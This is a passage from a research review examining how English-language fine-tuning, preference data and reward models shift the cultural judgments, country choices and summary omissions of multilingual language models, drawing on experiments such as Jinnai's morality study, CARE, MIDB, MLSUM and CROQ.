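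This is evidence against a strong effect of language alone, but only indirectly relevant to English supervision. English was not one of the four main training languages, and the model learned to fill gaps in running text rather than to answer prompts. Most of the analysis also used a 0.3-billion-parameter version of mT5, whose answers matched the survey data poorly before and after training.

### Whose judgments, and in which language

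*Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (Jinnai, 2024) varied the language of the examples and the origin of the judgments separately. It used two collections of short sentences, each sentence labeled for whether the behavior it describes is morally wrong. The sentences and labels in JCommonsenseMorality came from people in Japan, while those in ETHICS came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Jinnai machine-translated each collection into the other language, which gave four training sets of 14,000 items, and used DPO to train three Japanese models on each set.

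The table shows how often the models agreed with the Japanese labels on new sentences.

| Training set | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Japanese judgments, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese judgments, in English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| English speakers' judgments, in Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| English speakers' judgments, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

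The origin of the judgments mattered more than their language in all three models, though by less than one point in Swallow. Translating the Japanese judgments into English lowered performance by 10.7 points in CALM2, 5.5 in llm-jp and 1.8 in Swallow. Replacing them with English speakers' judgments, written in Japanese, lowered it by 29.3, 12.6 and 2.6 points.

If that holds more widely, developers can't remove English-centric content by translating the fine-tuning data. The examples would be in fluent Japanese but still contain American, Canadian and British judgments.

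Besides nationality, the two collections differ in the situations they describe and the crowdwork platforms they come from. The test sentences also came from the same collection as the Japanese training data, which gave models trained on that data an advantage that need not be cultural. The results on the ETHICS test set leave the size of this advantage unclear. CALM2 did best on that set after training on ETHICS, as expected from such an advantage, but Swallow did best after training on the Japanese judgments.

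Training on English speakers' judgments also helped, raising agreement with the Japanese labels by 14 to 24 points in llm-jp and Swallow. This makes sense because people in Japan and North America agree on much of everyday morality. But some of the gain may come from learning the required answer format, since llm-jp scored below the 50 percent that random guessing would give before it was trained.

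Jinnai then tried a more typical kind of English supervision. The prompts were real questions that English-speaking users had put to chatbots, in machine translation. CALM2 wrote two Japanese answers to each, and a reward model chose the better one. About 40 percent of the messages behind that reward model were English, another 40 percent Spanish and only 0.4 percent Japanese. DPO on these choices raised CALM2's agreement with the Japanese labels from 55.6 to 72.1 percent, and its score on a general test of Japanese conversation rose from 6.1 to 6.7 out of 10. On ETHICS, accuracy fell from 75.4 to 61.2 percent, possibly because the model had become less fluent in English. (The paper's conclusion states that accuracy rose on both morality tests, which contradicts its own results.)

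So supervision with very little Japanese input made the model's judgments more Japanese. A simple theory of English-centric transfer would predict the opposite. One reason may be that CALM2 had written all the candidate answers. The reward model could only choose between answers that a Japanese model was already inclined to write, whereas SFT on translated answers would have introduced new content. Training directly on Japanese judgments still worked better, at 78.4 percent.

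One of Jinnai's examples shows a difference in framing, in Entman's sense, between two versions of CALM2. The test sentence was "I'm addicted to gambling", which the Japanese annotators had labeled as wrong. The version trained on Japanese judgments called gambling morally wrong and listed consequences such as lost money and ruined lives. The version trained on translated prompts didn't judge whether it was wrong, but defined it as a possible social problem if it involved addiction or debt. One hand-picked example can't show how common this difference is, and the accuracy figures don't measure it.

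### Replacing English data with local data

If English supervision pushes out local knowledge, replacing that supervision with local data should bring some of the knowledge back. *CARE* (Guo, Naous et al., 2025) tested this with 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. They covered local entities, opinions, social norms, everyday common sense, and language and proverbs. To fill gaps in existing datasets, native speakers studying abroad wrote additional questions, drawing on online posts about culture shock. Native speakers then rated answers from nine models for cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 10.

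Guo and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO, using the best and worst answers to each question as preference pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on translations of two general-purpose English preference datasets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, and on the Chinese and Japanese parts of HelpSteer3. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to 150 new questions per culture. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators.

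The table gives the change in score from the original models, averaged over all four.

| Preference data | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | +0.48 | +0.45 | +0.22 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | +0.08 | +0.34 | not tested |
| OpenOrca, translated | −0.17 | +0.15 | −0.21 |
| HelpSteer3, not translated | −0.25 | not tested | −0.04 |

The local data gave the largest average gain in every language. The Chinese comparison with UltraFeedback was the most closely matched in size, with about 1,500 local pairs and 1,700 translated ones, and the local pairs gave better results in all four models. The effect of translated English preferences varied. UltraFeedback improved scores in six of eight cases, while OpenOrca lowered all four Japanese scores.

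The HelpSteer3 result suggests that translation wasn't the main problem, since its untranslated pairs helped no more than the translated datasets. CARE may have helped more because its questions were about culture. It also had an advantage because the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. But Guo and colleagues also found gains on BLEnD and on most of another outside benchmark, so the models had not merely adapted to CARE's style.

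A smaller experiment with Llama 3.1 8B came closer to isolating the subject matter. It kept the language, the native raters and the number of pairs the same (675 in Chinese and 547 in Arabic) and varied only which cultures the questions were about. Training only on pairs about foreign cultures gave lower scores on the local culture than training that included local pairs. An equal mix of local and foreign pairs worked best, so examples about other countries don't necessarily push out local knowledge. The problem may be a shortage of local examples more than the presence of foreign ones.

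Another approach is to keep the translated data and repair it. *MIDB* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) started with machine translations of Alpaca into 16 languages. Alpaca is a set of 52,000 English prompts and answers generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Language experts spent 485 working days correcting 36,800 of the translated pairs. One Japanese prompt asked for three common punctuation marks, but the answer listed English ones. Another prompt, to write a poem starting with the letter A, makes no sense in Thai. The researchers trained a model on these corrections and used it to repair the rest of the data.

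They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either the plain translations or the repaired ones and tested both versions on BLEnD.

| Language | Plain translations | Repaired | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 15.0% | 16.9% | 1.8 |
| Greek | 18.7% | 22.0% | 3.3 |
| Spanish | 25.0% | 28.5% | 3.5 |
| Indonesian | 20.6% | 25.3% | 4.7 |
| Korean | 18.5% | 24.2% | 5.7 |

(These scores are not comparable with those of Han and colleagues, because here the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list, and half of the prompts told it to answer as a native of the culture.)

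Liu and colleagues report the gains as relative improvements of 12 to 31 percent, which makes them look larger than the absolute gains of 2 to 6 percentage points. Even after the repairs, the model got more than 70 percent of the answers wrong in every language. Better fine-tuning data can't supply much of the local knowledge that pretraining left out.

The repairs also changed several things at once. About 53 percent of the experts' corrections adapted content or wording to the local culture, 24 percent fixed translation errors, and 23 percent fixed problems already in the English original, such as incomplete explanations. The repaired data also improved general instruction-following, so some of the BLEnD gain may come from clearer or more complete answers. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues would have needed a version of the data with only the translation and content fixes. They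 also give no BLEnD score for Llama 3 before fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the plain translations had done any harm.

### How much of the cause is English supervision?

The CARE experiments allow a rough comparison between preference training and additional pretraining. Guo and colleagues tested Swallow versions of three models, which had received additional pretraining and instruction tuning on Japanese text. These scored 1.1 to 3.1 points higher on Japanese culture than the original models. Preference training on CARE then added 0.1 to 0.4 points. The comparison is uneven because the Swallow training was much larger and included instruction tuning, but the result agrees with the finding of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that pretraining usually matters more.

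Still, the experiments give good evidence that supervision can change how well a model's answers fit a particular culture. What the examples are about and whose judgments they contain appear to matter more than the language they are written in. Jinnai's models learned more about Japanese morality from Japanese people's judgments in English than from foreign judgments in Japanese, and the native-language HelpSteer3 pairs did little to improve results on Chinese or Japanese culture. The share of English text in a fine-tuning dataset is therefore a poor guide to how English-centric the resulting model will be.

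The evidence is much weaker for framing and omission. These experiments measured sentiment scores, multiple-choice answers, short factual answers, moral labels and ratings of overall appropriateness. A model could improve on all of them and still organize its explanation of a war or a welfare system around American concerns. CARE comes closest to measuring framing and omission, because native speakers rated full written answers, but each answer got a single score, so we can't tell whether it lost points for a wrong fact, a foreign frame or a missing local institution. None of the experiments compared a model trained on English speakers' answers with one trained on local writers' answers to the same open-ended prompts. That comparison would best isolate the effect of English supervision on framing.

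## Experiments on summarizers trained with English labels or ratings

Summarization is useful for studying omissions because the source document shows everything that a summary could have kept. Researchers have trained summarizers on English labels that mark which sentences belong in a summary, or on English ratings of finished summaries. A model learns what matters in a text from either kind of data, so either could carry English habits into other languages.

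### How English labels mark the important sentences

An extractive summarizer copies whole sentences from a document instead of writing its own. To train one, developers need a label for every sentence: 1 if it belongs in the summary and 0 if it doesn't. Most datasets contain only a summary that a person wrote, so developers derive the labels with a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with an empty selection.
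2. Add the sentence that most increases the selection's overlap with the human summary.
3. Repeat until no remaining sentence increases the overlap.

The selected sentences, called oracle sentences, get the label 1. The usual measure of overlap is ROUGE. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. If that series has $\ell$ words, the selection has $n$ and the human summary has $m$, then

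$$P = \frac{\ell}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{\ell}{m}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. In effect, a sentence counts as important if it shares wording with the human summary.

The standard English training set, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs about 287,000 news articles with their bullet-point highlights. English news reports tend to put the main points first, so the oracle sentences cluster near the top. *MLSUM* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) compares this dataset with articles from one news outlet in each of five other languages. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for a random extract, the first three sentences and the oracle sentences.

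| Language | Random extract | First three sentences | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.2 | 35.2 | 53.6 |
| German | 10.2 | 33.1 | 52.3 |
| Turkish | 11.3 | 28.9 | 45.8 |
| French | 11.9 | 19.7 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 12.6 | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Russian | 6.7 | 5.9 | 29.8 |

In English, a trained neural model scored 35.4, almost the same as using the article's first three sentences as the summary. A model can therefore learn little more from this data than to copy the opening and still appear competent. In Spanish, the opening scored barely higher than a random extract.

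Scialom and colleagues conclude that French and Spanish articles spread their main information over more sentences than English ones do. But some of the difference comes from summary length. The Spanish summaries average 21 words and the English ones 56, so three sentences are usually too long to match a Spanish summary well. The Spanish articles also all come from *El País*, whose house style may not be typical.

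English defaults can enter a summarizer even without English supervision. TextRank, an older algorithm that picks the sentences most similar to the rest of the document, needs no training. It scored 28.6 in English but 9.5 in Spanish and 12.6 in French. Scialom and colleagues suspect that its settings fit English too closely.

### Neural Label Search

*Neural Label Search for Zero-Shot Multi-Lingual Extractive Summarization* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines how well English labels suit other languages. In one example, an article says that a man "was never charged in that Caribbean Nation", and the human summary says that he was "never charged" in a woman's disappearance. The article's sentence gets the label 1 because it shares words with the summary. After translation into German, the two texts share fewer word sequences, and the sentence gets the label 0.

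They also translated the CNN/Daily Mail test articles into Russian and Turkish and recalculated the oracle sentences. These were mostly near the start in English, somewhat later in Russian and later still in Turkish. Since the articles were the same, the shift came from translation changing which words matched between article and summary, not from how Turkish journalists write. Turkish, for example, adds many suffixes, so a noun may have one form in the article and another in the summary, and ROUGE can miss the match.

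Neural Label Search combines the original English labels with three other sets, which Jia and colleagues made by translating or paraphrasing the articles and summaries in different ways. Two small networks learn how much weight to give each label. The training articles are in English, with half their words replaced by dictionary translations. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the MLSUM articles.

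| Training | German | Spanish | French | Russian | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English labels | 32.05 | 19.49 | 22.20 | 8.70 | 27.64 | 22.02 |
| English labels, with word replacement | 32.37 | 21.03 | 23.67 | 9.34 | 30.10 | 23.30 |
| Neural Label Search | 34.95 | 21.20 | 23.59 | 10.13 | 31.49 | 24.27 |
| Labels in the target language | 41.28 | 21.99 | 24.12 | 10.44 | 33.29 | 26.22 |

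More than half of the average gain came from word replacement, which leaves the labels unchanged. In a separate comparison, labels from translated articles and summaries averaged 23.05, against 23.58 for the original English labels, and were better only in Russian. Combining several sets of labels did help.

The scores also suggest that English labels did not simply teach the model to pick the opening sentences. If they had, it should have scored about the same in every language as a summary made of the first three sentences. It scored much higher in Spanish (19.5 against 13.7) and slightly lower in Turkish (27.6 against 28.9).

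ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary includes what local readers consider important. Jia and colleagues therefore had five people rank the summaries of each of 20 German articles by importance and redundancy. Neural Label Search came first 28 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the model trained with plain English labels. However, the participants read everything in English translation, so their rankings may not match those of German newspaper readers.

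### How a late fact could drop out

In an invented example of the kind of omission that English labels could cause, a Turkish newspaper reports on a school, and a summarizer trained on those labels estimates the probability that each sentence belongs in the summary.

| Position | Sentence, in translation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The education minister visited the district on Monday. | 0.81 |
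| 2 | The ministry will replace the town's primary school. | 0.77 |
| 3 | Construction will cost 90 million lira. | 0.58 |
| 4 | Pupils will use a neighboring school until then. | 0.41 |
| 5 | Parents welcomed the decision. | 0.22 |
| 6 | The old building failed an earthquake inspection in 2019, but the ministry kept it open. | 0.47 |

The summarizer keeps the three sentences with the highest probabilities, so the summary covers the visit, the new school and the cost. Every sentence is accurate and in natural Turkish. But the summary describes a ministry building a school and omits the article's report that the ministry left children in an unsafe one. In Entman's terms, this omission removes the cause of the problem and the grounds for a moral judgment. If labels that favored later sentences had raised the sixth sentence's probability to 0.60, the summary would have included the failed inspection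 instead of the cost.

ROUGE would count the missing inspection as a few missing words, no worse than leaving out the cost. The omission alone wouldn't show that English labels were responsible, because the Turkish outlet in MLSUM also puts much of its main content first, and a model trained on Turkish labels might drop the same sentence. Finding the cause would require comparing the models trained on English and Turkish labels on the same articles.

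### How ratings steer a summarizer

Most current summarizers write their own sentences, and developers often use ratings to improve them. A reward model gives a score $r(x, y)$ to a summary $y$ of a document $x$. If annotators compared summaries in pairs, the Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

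Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the summary that the annotator chose. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen summary scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. The loss depends on which summary won, not on why. An annotator who chose it for its grammar and one who chose it because it named the right local agency would give the reward model the same signal.

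Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the summarizer writes $n$ candidates and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The summarizer itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, it does, and the training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term penalizes $\pi_\theta$ for drifting from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

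Best-of-$n$ can filter out a fact that only some of the candidates contain, though it can't add one that none of them contains. If half the candidates mention the failed inspection and the reward model scores the other half slightly higher, the selected summary will tend to leave the inspection out.

### English ratings for summaries in other languages

Wu and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on ratings in one language can improve summaries in another. They used a dataset of rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They built both the summarizers and the reward models on mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. Annotators had rated each summary on six questions. Wu and colleagues trained the reward model to predict only the last rating, which they regarded as covering the other five.

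Each summarizer was first trained on example summaries in the target language, so English entered only through the ratings. Google's PaLM 2 was the main LLM judge. The table shows how often it preferred the best of 64 candidates to an ordinary output from the same summarizer. A rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement.

| Language of the summaries | English ratings | Ratings in the same language |
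|---|---|---|
| German | 56.4% | 52.3% |
| Spanish | 66.1% | 62.4% |
| Russian | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| Turkish | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Vietnamese | 63.1% | 58.0% |

English ratings gave better results than local ones in all five languages, and evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge supported this. Across all 30 pairs of different languages, using the reward model directly worked slightly better than translating the ratings and training a new one (58.8 against 57.5 percent). English was most often the best source language. It also had the most ratings, about 14,000 against roughly 8,000 for each of the others, but the number of ratings did not explain the overall ranking of the languages.

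English ratings had a less clear advantage when people judged the summaries. With best-of-64 selection, judges preferred the improved Spanish summaries 67.4 percent of the time with English ratings and 69.0 percent with Spanish ones. With reinforcement learning, they preferred them 65.9 percent of the time with English ratings and 62.7 percent with Spanish ones. Each comparison used at most 250 documents, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

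The human preference rates above 70 percent in the abstract come from a second experiment, on chatbot replies, in which Spanish ratings improved English replies. When English ratings guided Spanish replies, people preferred the result only 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent when Spanish ratings guided them.

Wu and colleagues suggest that ratings in a different language from the summarizer's can work better because a reward model also learns accidental preferences for certain words. A summarizer in the same language as the ratings can score higher by using those words, while one in another language rarely produces them. The evidence for this is weak, because word choice alone explained almost as much of the variation in scores when the reward model and the summaries were in different languages (63 percent) as when they shared one (65 percent).

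The results suggest that the ratings reflected general standards of quality more than anything specific to a country. With reinforcement learning, for instance, English summaries improved most with Vietnamese ratings, which would be surprising if the ratings depended much on national priorities.

English example summaries were a poorer substitute for local ones. When Wu and colleagues trained the Turkish summarizer on translated English examples, the preference rate with English ratings fell from 67.2 to 47.1 percent. Translation errors explain only part of the drop, since Turkish examples translated into English and back still gave 61.7 percent. The English and Turkish examples also differed in subject and style. When the researchers used only how-to guides in every language, the gap generally narrowed, and translated English examples gave better results than local ones in Russian and Vietnamese,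 so the model had evidently learned the genre of its examples as well as how to summarize.

### What a win rate leaves out

For many languages, the realistic alternative to English ratings is no ratings. English ratings clearly raised the judged quality of summaries in these experiments, so a developer who rejected them for fear of English-centric framing would give users worse summaries to avoid a harm that nobody has demonstrated.

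But a win rate shows only which summary a judge preferred. The instructions asked judges to consider coverage (whether a summary includes the important information), coherence and accuracy, but judges gave only one overall choice, so a more fluent summary could win despite leaving out the failed inspection. The instructions were adapted from an English set and defined a coherent summary as one "free of English errors", whatever its language.

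In a footnote, Wu and colleagues assume that a good English text is still good after translation into Spanish, but add that people may judge texts differently across languages where culture-specific factors matter. They expect ratings to transfer less well in those cases, which they didn't test. Their experiments show that criteria for a good summary transfer between languages, but not that framing does, because they didn't compare what the summaries omitted or how the summaries presented events.

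Overall scores can also improve while a particular fault gets worse. In *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 19,530 examples in six languages. The document and its summary were often in different languages. Human evaluators then checked 100 samples for factual errors.

| Model | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Invented events | Wrong details | Wrong entities |
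|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, before | 21.5 | 17% | 13% | 12% |
| Llama 2 13B, after | 37.7 | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Vicuna 13B, before | 22.9 | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| Vicuna 13B, after | 38.0 | 17% | 16% | 6% |

Wang and colleagues think the invented events come from the human summaries in the training data, whose writers may have added background that wasn't in the document. If so, fine-tuning teaches a model to supply background of its own, and an English-centric default could enter there. The experiment can't test this, since it had no version trained only on English examples and the evaluators did not record whose background the models added. (Audits of newer models also find errors in their summaries.)

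### Accuracy on translated tests

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with newer models in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They collected 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained reward models on each version, starting from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They tested the reward models on a translation of RewardBench, an English benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers.

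In every language, the English-trained reward models were more accurate on average, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. Their largest gains were on reasoning questions, including 26.7 points in Chinese with Llama. But on ordinary Chinese chat, they were 14.0 points less accurate with Llama and 11.1 points less accurate with Qwen. An average that includes mathematics and programming can rise even when accuracy falls on ordinary conversation, where local expectations matter more.

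Apart from translation errors, the design changes only the language of the ratings. The Korean data were translated English preferences, so the experiment can't show how English preferences compare with Korean ones. The result also doesn't mean that reward models work equally well in every language. *M-RewardBench* (2024) covers 23 languages and found a significant gap between English and the others, and *mR3* (2025) describes the same weakness in later models.

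### Tests of cultural preferences in reward models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested reward models on questions about 10 cultures, each written in that culture's language. The questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and figurative language. The reward model has to pick the culturally appropriate answer from four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5 percent, and questions about values were the hardest.

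Zhang and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model, then tested the copies on cultural tasks. The reward models' accuracy on the new benchmark explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the copies' results, while their accuracy on M-RewardBench, which consists of translated English questions, explained less than 10 percent. This weakens the case for using scores on translated benchmarks, including the one Hong and colleagues used, to justify relying on English-trained reward models.

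In a further test, they edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. Some edits changed the cultural content, and others changed only the wording, the language or an explicit mention of the culture. The best reward models' scores changed mainly with the content, while weaker models' scores changed more with the surface edits. Some also scored the English version of an answer higher than its translations. Higher scores for English text don't show a preference for English-centric content. The benchmark also relies partly on English sources, since GPT-4o translated many of the questions from English reference works and surveys.

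A reward model's agreement with human raters can vary by country even when all the conversations are in English. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used English conversations rated by people in seven countries. An existing reward model agreed with raters in Mexico 51.6 percent of the time, hardly better than chance, and with raters in South Africa 64.1 percent of the time. Further training on each country's own ratings raised average agreement from 58.6 to 62.1 percent, though agreement fell in South Africa. Oh and colleagues didn't include American or British raters, so the results don't show whether the original reward model agreed with them more.

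*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) provides more direct evidence of an American preference. The researchers took 554 English questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling 7B reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Among the countries that Gallup had asked Americans about, the model's ranking closely matched the Americans' ranking, with correlations of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023. Without similar polls from elsewhere, it's unclear how specifically American this ranking is, since Canadians or Germans might rank the countries much the same way.

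The language model trained with this reward model did not adopt the ranking. Its preferences stayed close to the base model's, probably because the training prompts rarely included questions about favorite countries. An English-centric reward model can therefore leave a model's opinions on a subject unchanged if the training prompts never cover that subject.

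## Comparisons of training stages and audits of training data

Some developers of open models release the base model alongside the finished assistant, and a few also release the versions in between. Researchers can ask each version the same questions and see when a lean toward one culture appears. If the base model's answers refer to many countries and the assistant's refer mostly to one, the change happened in post-training.

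Comparing training stages doesn't require training a model, but it is less precise than experiments that vary the training examples directly. Post-training changes the language of the data, its subjects, the format of the answers and the training method at the same time. A stage comparison can therefore link English-centric framing to post-training as a whole, but not to English supervision in particular. Base models also need a different kind of prompt, which may account for part of any difference between stages.

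### Which country a model chooses

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) introduced CROQ, a set of 1,320 open questions about culture that name no place, with 20 questions on each of 66 subjects, such as mythology, etiquette and labor. A typical question is what values shape family life. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions in English. The researchers removed accidental references to places, then produced versions in 23 other languages by machine translation and post-editing. They prompted models to answer briefly and to choose the place themselves.

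The researchers put every question to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, in all 24 languages. An LLM judge then listed up to five countries that each answer referred to. The judge was right in 98 percent of the 264 cases they checked by hand.

The models usually chose a country where the language of the prompt is official. The share of questions for which they did so ranged by model from 43 percent for Command R to 78 percent for GPT-4o mini. The share varied even more by language, as this selection shows. Each row covers 10,560 prompts (1,320 questions to eight models).

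| Language of the prompt | Country of that language | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 27% | 19% |
| Russian | 36% | 13% | 6% |
| Chinese | 48% | 20% | 14% |
| Korean | 59% | 10% | 12% |
| Spanish | 66% | 8% | 6% |
| German | 70% | 5% | 2% |
| Swahili | 78% | 2% | 4% |
| Assamese | 83% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

These results don't fit the simple account that English-heavy training makes the United States the default everywhere. In German, the models named the United States in only about one answer in fifty. When they chose a foreign country, it was often Japan. They named Japan more often than the United States in 11 of the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, and less often in the other 11. Japan even came first in English, where the United States counts as a home country.

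The choice of country also depended on the subject. The United States led among foreign countries for geography and the economy, while Japan fell to third or fourth place for politics and history. A model may pick Japan for a question about etiquette just because many people write about Japanese etiquette.

CROQ has an important limit as a test of English-centric framing. Its prompt makes the model choose a place, which users seldom do, and the language is an obvious hint. A model could pick Germany for every German question and still describe German schools or courts as departures from American ones, and the counts would not show it.

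### How more countries can mean less balance

To measure how evenly a model spreads its answers, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used normalized entropy. In its standard form, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $K$ is the number of different countries the model named and $p_i$ is the share of mentions that went to country $i$. A value of 1 means that the model named all of them equally often. The value approaches 0 as one country takes nearly all the mentions.

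Suppose one model gives 100 answers and names four countries 25 times each. Its entropy is 1. Another model names ten countries in 100 answers, but 82 of the answers are about the United States and the other nine countries get two each. Its entropy is only 0.38, even though it names more countries. Those nine countries appear so rarely that a user would hardly notice them.

Something similar happened to OLMo-2-7B, part of an open model family whose developers also publish the version after SFT. For this model and its successor, the table shows how the shares for the United States and Japan changed during training, counting only questions that got a usable answer.

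| Version | Countries named | Normalized entropy | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 102 | 0.84 | 8% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B, after SFT | 151 | 0.63 | 49% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B, final | 158 | 0.64 | 45% | 13% |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 114 | 0.74 | 26% | 5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, after SFT | 145 | 0.66 | 17% | 32% |
| Olmo-3-7B, final | 124 | 0.64 | 13% | 37% |

After SFT, OLMo-2-7B named 50% more countries, but nearly half of its answers were about the United States. The later training stages barely changed this.

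Normalized entropy can fall just because $K$ has grown, since $\ln K$ is in the denominator. The quantity $K^H$ avoids this problem by giving the number of countries that would produce the same unnormalized entropy if the model named them all equally often. For OLMo-2-7B, this number falls from about 49 to 24 and ends at 26, so the model's answers did become concentrated on fewer countries.

Post-training does not always concentrate a model's answers, however. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared 12 finished models with their base versions, and the answers became more concentrated in nine and more spread out in three. They state that entropy fell in all 12, but their figures show a slight rise for Gemma 2 9B, from 0.70 to 0.71. For Gemma 2 27B, normalized entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.73 while $K^H$ rose from about 29 to 40. OLMo-2-32B shows the same pattern.

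### What the stage comparison shows about the United States

The direction of the change also varied. SFT greatly increased the share of answers about the United States in OLMo-2-7B, but in Olmo-3-7B it reduced that share and increased Japan's. Both models are the same size and come from the same developer, so the difference probably lies in the training data or recipe, and SFT itself does not seem to favor one country.

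In the eight other model pairs, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, post-training on average increased the preference for Japan but not for the United States. As a share of the questions with usable answers, Japan went from 14 to 26 percent and the United States from 28 to 26 percent. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues report a sharp rise in mentions of both countries, and the average raw counts did rise, from 148 to 341 for Japan and from 299 to 343 for the United States. But the base models left an average of 243 questions without a usable answer, and the finished models only 13, so the counts can rise without any change in preference.

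The averages hide large differences between models. After post-training, Mistral 7B mentioned the United States four times as often, while all three Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, mentioned it less and mentioned China much more. In the smallest Qwen model, China's share rose from 3 to 24 percent.

Differences in the prompts may explain part of these changes. The prompt for the base models contained four worked examples, two of which named a country, and a fifth to complete. The prompt for the finished models contained only the question. To check whether this mattered, the researchers gave the base prompt to three finished OLMo models. The balance of countries shifted somewhat, especially in the 7-billion-parameter models, but the lean toward Japan, the United States and India remained.

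The stage comparison used only English prompts, so it is evidence about post-training but not about cross-lingual transfer. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared stages in other languages by putting their questions that name no country, such as the one about the emergency number, to 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They measured American bias as the share of responses containing the answer valid for the United States minus the share expected from coincidence. Averaged over 11 languages other than English, this bias was significantly higher in the instruction-tuned models.

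That is closer to what a theory of English-centric transfer would predict. However, a response counts as American if the American answer appears anywhere in it. Instruction tuning may teach a model to list several countries in its replies, which would raise the score even if the model's first choice stayed the same. Like any comparison of training stages, this one also can't single out English supervision as the cause.

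### Opinions before and after post-training

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang compared nine models built on Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B to trace national leanings through the training stages. They measured how closely each model's distribution of answers to 245 international survey questions matched that of people in each of seven countries.

All the post-training methods moved the models toward American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. For instance, before post-training, Llama 2's answers agreed with Nigerian opinion 2.5 percentage points more than with American opinion. Afterward, they agreed with American opinion 3.5 points more. The gap between agreement with American opinion and agreement with opinion in Germany, Australia and Brazil did not change significantly. The shift was therefore toward a group of countries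 that includes the United States, and it was only a few points.

The same study shows that English supervision can favor Americans even among English speakers. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and guessed the secret word. The base models did about equally well on all three varieties. SFT raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers.

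Post-training doesn't always push models toward the American side. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven pairs of base and chat models short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had each model choose which country acted more justifiably. They swapped the order of the countries to cancel out any bias toward the first option. They also asked which country acted less justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which this usually reversed the choice.

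In six of the seven pairs, the chat version leaned more toward the developer's side than the base version did. The three Western models became less favorable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favorable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most. Its base version was neutral between China and other countries, but its chat version favored China at odds of about 18 to 1, even in English. None of the other Chinese chat models clearly favored China.

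Six out of seven could be luck, since seven fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. The Mistral base model gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, so its apparent neutrality means little. A neutral result from any base model may only mean that the question didn't bring out a preference the model had already learned.

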